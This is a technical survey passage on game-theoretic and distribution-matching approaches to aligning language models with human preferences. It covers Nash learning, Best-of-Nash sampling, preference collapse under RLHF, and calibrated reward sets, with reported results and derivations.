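The 14 summarisation models mentioned earlier come from Munos and colleagues' test of self-play on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Eight of the models trained against opponents that gave different weights to the starting model. A weight of 0 is plain self-play, a weight of 1 means training against the fixed starting model, and values in between are versions of Nash-MD. The table shows how often each model beat one trained by ordinary RLHF and how often it beat the starting model.

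| Weight on the starting model | Wins against the RLHF model | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The best Nash-MD variant beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time, the highest of six Nash-MD results. The adjacent entry in the table scored 51.9%. Sampling error is at most 2.3 points, so the choice of examples for judging doesn't explain the gap, and some of it probably reflects variation between training runs. Nash-MD with a small weight therefore likely has a typical advantage of less than ten points.

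Munos and colleagues say their comparison of Nash-MD with RLHF isn't fair. Nash-MD learned from a preference model and RLHF from a reward model, and either model could be better for reasons unrelated to games. They also did not try to tune each method's settings, and they present the experiment as an illustration that Nash-MD can run on a language model.

The comparison among the game-based methods is more informative, because they shared a preference model and the same settings. The model that trained against the fixed starting model was the worst of these, and it beat even the starting model less often than the others did, probably because the opponent was too weak. Once nearly every decent summary beats the opponent, the differences in reward between good summaries are tiny, and the KL penalty outweighs them. The last column also shows that a weak opponent does little to distinguish models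 in an evaluation. The models' win rates against the starting model span fewer than five points, compared with 45 against the RLHF model.

Munos and colleagues also tried an opponent whose parameters were a running average of the model's past parameters, which takes fewer resources than playing against all the past policies. The two final models trained this way won 46.8% and 32.0% of comparisons with the RLHF model, so neither improved on it.

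### Results on chat models

Nan and colleagues (2026) report a more careful test, which compares DENPO with INPO and with XPO, an exploratory version of DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for three rounds with 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round, and repeated every training run three times. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed opponent, and AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for length. The figures below use gpt-4o-mini as the judge, and their ranges are standard deviations across the three runs.

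| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1 ± 1.5% | 45.3 ± 2.6% |
| INPO, usual step size | 53.7 ± 0.4% | 50.8 ± 1.9% |
| INPO, step size 8 times larger | 30.2 ± 2.4% | 17.7 ± 5.4% |
| DENPO, usual step size | 52.0 ± 1.3% | 50.7 ± 2.1% |
| DENPO, step size 8 times larger | 58.3 ± 1.0% | 55.1 ± 2.2% |

At the usual step size, INPO and DENPO perform about equally. DENPO does better when the steps are larger and the KL penalty is a quarter as strong, settings at which INPO ends up worse than the starting model. The best DENPO model beats the best INPO model by 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. With gpt-4-turbo as the AlpacaEval judge, the lead shrinks to 2.1 points, 47.9% against 45.8%. Either or both of the stabilising term and the explorer could be responsible, and these figures don't show which.

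The experiment provides better evidence about optimisation than about equilibria. A reward model supplied the preferences during training, so they followed a single ranking of the responses to each prompt and couldn't form cycles. Without the KL penalty, Nash learning and ordinary reward maximisation would both aim for the highest-scoring response. The gains over XPO may therefore come from other differences, such as the loss function, the size of the updates or XPO's practice of drawing half its candidates from the reference policy. The benchmarks also measure win rates against one fixed opponent, whereas Nash learning aims to perform well against every opponent.

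The preference model used in training may also be wrong. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary choose both the opposing policy and the preference probabilities, within a set distance of the estimated ones. For a single pair, a distance of about 0.02 in the paper's measure is enough to turn a 60% preference into a tie. The limit applies to all pairs together, so the adversary changes the narrow preferences on which the policy depends most. The trained policy therefore avoids relying on responses whose lead could be noise.

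Solving this game exactly is intractable in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve a four-player approximation, which converges on average at a rate of 1/√T. On summarisation, outside judge models preferred their method's output to Nash-MD's in five of six configurations. This is weak evidence on its own, since a method with no real advantage would do at least that well 11% of the time if the configurations were independent. Ahmed and colleagues say their experiments illustrate the method but don't verify its guarantee.

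### Computing an equilibrium when answering

A developer can also look for the equilibrium without changing the model. Hosseini and colleagues propose Best-of-Nash, which changes only the last step of best-of-n sampling. It draws N responses to the prompt, compares every pair with a preference model, uses linear programming to find the equilibrium among the N responses, and samples its answer from that equilibrium. The choice is random only when the preference model's comparisons contain ties or cycles.

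With 64 candidates, the preference model has to run 2,016 times, compared with 64 for a reward model. Solving the linear programme also becomes slow as N grows. The second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear programme with self-play among the candidates, using optimistic updates and returning the average policy.

Two quantities determine how well this can work. The first, ε, is the preference model's typical error, measured as the square root of its average squared error on pairs from the starting model. The second, C, measures how thinly the starting model spreads its probability, and it equals one divided by the probability of the least likely response. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most

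3 · ε · C

provided that N is at least 4 · log(2/ε) · C. For Nash Mirror Descent the factor is 5 instead of 3.

A duality gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when 3εC is below 1. With a typical error of five percentage points, this requires every possible response to have a probability above 15%, which allows at most six responses. The bound is therefore useless for language models, which assign some texts far smaller probabilities.

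Hosseini and colleagues also prove a lower bound of εC/(2√2), so no method can remove the problem in general. Suppose the preference model predicts that y1 narrowly beats every other response. That may be true, or y2 may narrowly beat y1 and be the best response. The model's error is small in both cases, and the program can't distinguish them. Whichever of the two responses it favours, it does badly in the case where the other is best. When there are many responses, an error confined to one pair barely affects the average, so the preference model can be quite wrong about the pair that matters while ε stays small.

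The measured results are better than this suggests. Hosseini and colleagues drew 64 candidates from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without preference training, for 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the answers with the datasets' reference answers in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Other outcomes were draws, each worth half a win.

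| Dataset | One sample | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general requests) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On TL;DR, the result with 64 samples came close to that of the same model fine-tuned with DPO, and a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion. With only 100 prompts per dataset, the differences between Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent are well within the sampling error. The improvements over one sample are much larger, but any competent way of choosing among 64 responses should beat one sample, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from computing an equilibrium.

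## Picking winners or matching the spread of opinion

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 60% of people prefer A while 40% prefer B. A developer who maximises win rate should train the model to give A every time. Answering A wins more comparisons than answering B, whether the opponent answers A (50% against 40%) or B (60% against 50%). A is therefore the better choice against any opponent, and always giving A is the equilibrium of the preference game.

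Preference matching instead aims for the model to give each answer as often as people prefer it, so it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. This policy wins only 46% of comparisons with a model that always gives A. On any one occasion, 52% of users get the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the model always gives A. But people who prefer B get it 40% of the time instead of never.

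In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue for matching the spread of opinion. They give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain's decision might depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, but a model that always names the majority's favourite would not show the size of the split.

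### Deriving the matching policy

With more than two answers, a developer needs a rule that matches every pair at once. For any two responses, the share of the model's probability that goes to y should equal the share of people who prefer it:

π(y) / (π(y) + π(y')) = P(y ≻ y')

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the right-hand side is e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y')). The ratio π(y) / π(y') must therefore equal e^(r(y) − r(y')) for every pair, which leaves only one policy:

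π(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(z)

with the sum running over all responses z. In the sleep example, the answers have strengths 9, 3 and 1, so the matching policy gives A 69% of the time, B 23% and C 8%. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options, these are also the shares of people who would pick each answer from all three.

The rule matches preferences over texts, which can differ from the spread of opinion because a language model can word most answers in many ways. In the 60/40 case, the strengths of A and B are 3 and 2. If the model can word A in two ways that people like equally, the three texts have strengths 3, 3 and 2, and the matching policy gives some version of A 75% of the time instead of 60%.

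### Preference collapse

Standard RLHF doesn't produce the matching policy, even with a perfect reward model. Its solution multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r(y)/β), so in the 60/40 case it multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained model gives A.

| Reference policy's probability of A | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
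|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

Training matches people's preferences only when β is 1 and the reference policy is neutral between the answers. Xiao and colleagues call the mismatch that otherwise results an algorithmic bias. In its extreme form, which they call preference collapse, one opinion almost disappears. The last row shows that this can happen to the majority's opinion. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same family doesn't remove the bias, and that stopping training early only reduces it.

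To see whether this happens in practice, they drew two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta, and compared the probabilities. The reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect this is because the responses differ in length. If each token has a probability of one half, a response ten tokens longer than another is about a thousand times less likely.

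This is weaker evidence of neglected opinions than it may seem. Any particular long text is unlikely, but there are many long texts. If a model can give one short answer or any of a thousand long ones, and each long answer is a thousandth as likely as the short one, it still writes a long answer half the time.

The remedy of Xiao and colleagues is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability widely:

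E[r(y) − log π(y)]

By the same steps as in the proof for a fixed opponent, this equals a constant minus KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the matching policy, so π* is the only optimum. They also prove that no essentially different penalty works. Let R(π(y)) be an unknown term added to the reward. At the best policy, r(y) + R + π(y) · R' must be the same for every response, where R' is the slope of R. At the matching policy, r(y) is log π(y) plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives a differential equation whose solutions are

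R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with constants don't affect the choice of policy, because their average is the same for every policy. The entropy bonus must therefore have a weight of exactly one.

When they applied this objective directly to OPT-1.3B, the model wrote unnatural text. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. They attribute the result to the number of possible texts. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Under exact matching, the gibberish strings together would be more probable than one good answer unless the good answer scored at least 108 points higher.

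The practical version uses the entropy bonus only for responses whose reference probability is at least α, and keeps the usual KL penalty for the rest. In theory, the policy still matches preferences among the responses above the threshold. But the experiments use thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and no long response has a probability that high, so the threshold presumably applies to single tokens. The theorem covers only whole responses.

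The matching divergence compares how the language model's probabilities and the reward model's preferences divide between two responses to a prompt. It is the KL divergence between these two splits, averaged over prompts. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. A model that is certain of one response when the reward model gives that response 21% would have a divergence of 1.57, so the trained models were still far from matching.

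The outputs also became longer and less varied. In the best OPT-1.3B run, the average length rose from 110 to 229 and the entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.71, even though the method adds an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the model on responses above the threshold. The experiments targeted the reward model's preferences throughout, so they don't show whether the outputs matched people's opinions.

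### Comparisons as evidence of a target distribution

Another argument for matching is that comparisons describe a distribution, and training should recover it. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* over responses and prefers y to y' with probability p*(y) / (p*(y) + p*(y')). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with probabilities in place of strengths. They prove that an ideal reward model r then learns the distribution, because e^(r(y)) is proportional to p*(y). In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons, a small network recovered a distribution with two separate peaks.

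If the reward model already contains the target distribution, the developer doesn't need reinforcement learning to find a policy. Dumoulin and colleagues define the score of a response as log π(y) and train the language model directly on comparisons. At the optimum, π equals p*. DPO is similar but measures log π(y) relative to the reference policy, so it has the bias described above.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) builds on the same idea and raises an objection to the standard objective. As a developer collects more comparisons, the data should count for more and the KL penalty should shrink towards zero. But without the penalty, RLHF always gives the top-scoring answer, and with it, the reference policy keeps distorting the result however much data there is. The paper instead assumes a target model π* that reveals itself through

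P(y ≻ y') = π*(y)^γ / (π*(y)^γ + π*(y')^γ)

where γ is a positive number. Of the three objectives it derives, the one closest to RLHF adds an entropy term. For each of them, it proves that the distance from π* shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof requires the target to be among the models that training can produce, and the comparisons to cover the responses the target would give.

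Rearranging the formula gives π*(y) proportional to e^(r(y)/γ), so the target depends on the exponent γ. In the 60/40 case, the target gives A 60% of the time when γ = 1, 69% when γ = 0.5 and 98% when γ = 0.1. Comparisons can't determine which value is right, because each γ has a different target that fits the same choices equally well. The developer sets γ, usually between 0 and 1, and so decides how far to move from matching opinion towards picking the winner. The paper's experiments don't test that decision, since they report win rates and not distances from a target.

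Variation in annotators' choices can also come from mistakes. An annotator who picks a correct proof over a flawed one 90% of the time still wants a correct proof every time. She probably missed the flaw in the other 10%.

Dumoulin and colleagues warn that learning from comparisons may also fail when annotators have diverse viewpoints. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, so the Bradley–Terry scores are equal and the matching policy gives each answer a third of the time, even though nobody ranks B first. The scores fit the comparisons perfectly, so the problem doesn't show up in the data.

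### What a game's payoff can guarantee

In Nash learning, each player's payoff is its win probability. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where Ψ is any function, and ask which functions keep the equilibrium's useful properties. They assume that no two different responses tie. The conditions below apply to continuous functions, and t stands for any win probability.

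| Guarantee | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| If one response beats every other, the equilibrium always gives it | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t above ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |
| The same, and if no response beats every other, the equilibrium mixes several | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½), and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |
| The equilibrium gives only responses in the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½), and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |

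The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group. If y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle and each of them beats y4, the Smith set is the cycle, and an equilibrium with this guarantee never gives y4. The equality in the last row means that a win by some margin raises the payoff as much as a loss by the same margin lowers it. Raw win probabilities and log-odds both satisfy it, and using log-odds turns the game into a generalisation of RLHF.

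The condition in the first row depends only on which response the majority prefers. A preference model that outputs 90% when the true figure is 60% therefore leads to the right winner, as long as it gets every majority right and gives a response 50% against itself. But when the true figure is 51%, even a small error can change the winner.

Matching is incompatible with the guarantee in the first row. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the top-scoring response beats every other response, so with this guarantee the equilibrium always gives A in the 60/40 case. Shi and colleagues prove a stronger result: even under Bradley–Terry, no smooth payoff that a developer could learn from comparisons guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to a chosen target policy. Their result also covers payoffs without the first-row guarantee.

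The theorem applies to games where the payoff is the only incentive, and an entropy bonus changes the result. If the payoff is the log-odds, a player who gives y against y' receives r(y) − r(y'). With an entropy bonus of weight one, each player's best policy maximises its own average score plus entropy, whatever the opponent does. This is Xiao and colleagues' objective, so both players adopt the matching policy.

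### Showing several responses

If the model can show more than one response, it doesn't have to choose between A and B. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) let a model draw k responses independently and let the user pick a favourite. For the 60/40 case, the table gives the chance that a user finds her preferred answer.

| Responses shown | Model that always gives A | Matching policy |
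|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% |
| 3 | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 96% |

Cai and Zheng measure success by the chance that a random user prefers at least one of a method's k responses to a single response from any opponent. They prove that no method can guarantee more than k/(k + 1) in general. The Nash policy can fall far short of this bound, because when 51% of people prefer one answer, it repeats that answer k times, which doesn't help the other 49%.

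To reach the optimum, they define a game with k + 1 players. Each player gives one response and wins if the user likes it best. When all players use the same equilibrium policy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1), and none can do better by switching. An outside opponent facing k draws from that policy is in the same position as a player who switches, so it wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

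In the 60/40 case, with ties split equally, the equilibrium policy for this game picks A every time for k = 1, 80% of the time for k = 2, 68% for k = 3 and 62% for k = 5, approaching 60% as k grows. The best policy moves from picking the winner to matching the 60/40 split as the model shows more responses.

The guarantee improves slowly, reaching 90% with nine responses and 99% with ninety-nine. If an opponent also draws ℓ > 1 responses from a fixed policy, the guarantee falls to k/(k + ℓ). Few users would read nine answers, so Cai and Zheng suggest that a small model could predict which one the user would pick. The result then depends on that prediction.

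A model trained to write a list could show A and B together and satisfy everyone with two responses. Cai and Zheng favour independent draws because training a model to write lists is harder and a computer can generate separate responses in parallel. Independent draws also have the same worst-case guarantee as lists.

### Sets of calibrated reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with several weighted reward functions instead of one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that rank one response above the other equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the 60/40 case, a function that ranks A first would have weight 0.6 and one that ranks B first would have weight 0.4.

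The developer then trains one language model for each function and can use them in three ways:

- show the user answers from all the models, or combine them into one statement
- pick the model that best fits a preference the user has declared
- pick a model at random according to the weights, which gives A 60% of the time

Approximate calibration requires few reward functions. If the developer could copy the rankings of k randomly chosen people, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would keep the typical error to ten percentage points or less. But each annotator labels only a few pairs, so nobody knows their full rankings. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even with a single prompt and exactly known preference shares. Their practical method adds reward models one at a time, training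 each on the calibration error that remains.

They report that these sets have a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function. But the comparison treats a single function as predicting that everyone agrees on every pair, which makes it easy to beat. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can predict a 60/40 split.

Calibration also doesn't recover the groups behind the disagreement. In the example with rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, a set split equally between those two rankings is calibrated, and so is a set split equally among all six possible rankings. B is never on top in the first set, but it is on top in a third of the second.

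Some functions in a calibrated set could represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing such outliers reduces calibration only by a limited amount, but the guarantee is weak when opinion is divided. They define an outlier by comparison with the reward function that disagrees least with the population. If every pair splits 60 to 40, even that function disagrees with a random person 40% of the time. A function that disagreed 2.5 times as often would disagree with everyone, so no function can count as an outlier if the threshold is set above 2.5.

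### Risk-sensitive games

An average win rate can also hide how results vary. Suppose one response wins 50% of comparisons against each of an opponent's responses, while another wins 90% against half of them and 10% against the other half. Both average 50%. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, replace the average in Nash learning with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst cases. Over the worst half, the first response scores 50% and the second 10%.

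Changing the average this way could make the two players' positions unequal, and a developer would then have to train two models. Horwitz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of risk measures, one model playing against itself still reaches the equilibrium.

They present the method partly as a response to disagreement among people, but the version they focus on accounts for variation among the opponent's responses. Its pairwise probabilities are already averaged over people. In the 60/40 case, A does better than B whichever answer the opponent gives, so a risk-averse player still always gives A. Their general framework allows a risk measure over groups of annotators, which could be sensitive to the split.

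In their experiments on a safety dataset, a response won only if a judge model preferred it and a separate model rated it less harmful. On the worst 12.5% of 100 randomly chosen prompts, or about a dozen, their best risk-sensitive model won 37.1% of comparisons, against 27.1% for a similarly trained model without the risk measure. The reported standard deviations are 9.5 and 12.3 points. Two of the other risk-sensitive variants scored 30.8%. The risk-sensitive models also gave more consistent outputs, with a variance three to five times lower than the starting model's. That consistency is useful for safety, but it reduces the spread of answers.

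### Questions with a correct answer

Matching is hard to defend when a question has a correct answer. If 30% of annotators think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a matching model gives that answer 30% of the time, while a model that picks the winner always answers Canberra. But if 60% of annotators chose Sydney, picking the winner would always be wrong, while matching would be right 40% of the time. Preferences aren't a reliable measure of truth under either aim, so developers need to check facts another way.

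Xiao and colleagues call for matching the spread of opinion only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal views. Developers would then need to separate these prompts from the rest, and many prompts raise both kinds of question. Someone who asks how to treat a burn needs correct advice, but people may reasonably differ over how detailed or sympathetic the answer should be.

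On matters of opinion, the best choice depends on how people use the answers. A person who asks once and gets one response is more likely to be satisfied by the majority's answer. If there are two possible answers and a share p of people prefer the majority's, always giving that answer satisfies p of them, while matching the spread of opinion satisfies p² + (1 − p)². The difference is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when opinion splits 75 to 25, and is only about one point when it splits 51 to 49.

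Matching is more useful when variety across a model's answers matters, as in story writing, brainstorming or simulating a survey. If everyone who asks for a story idea gets the one most people prefer, their stories will resemble each other.

A user who wants to know what people think is better served by a response that gives both answers and describes how opinion is split. A model can write such a response without randomising. If judges prefer it to A alone and to B alone, training on win rates will also favour it.
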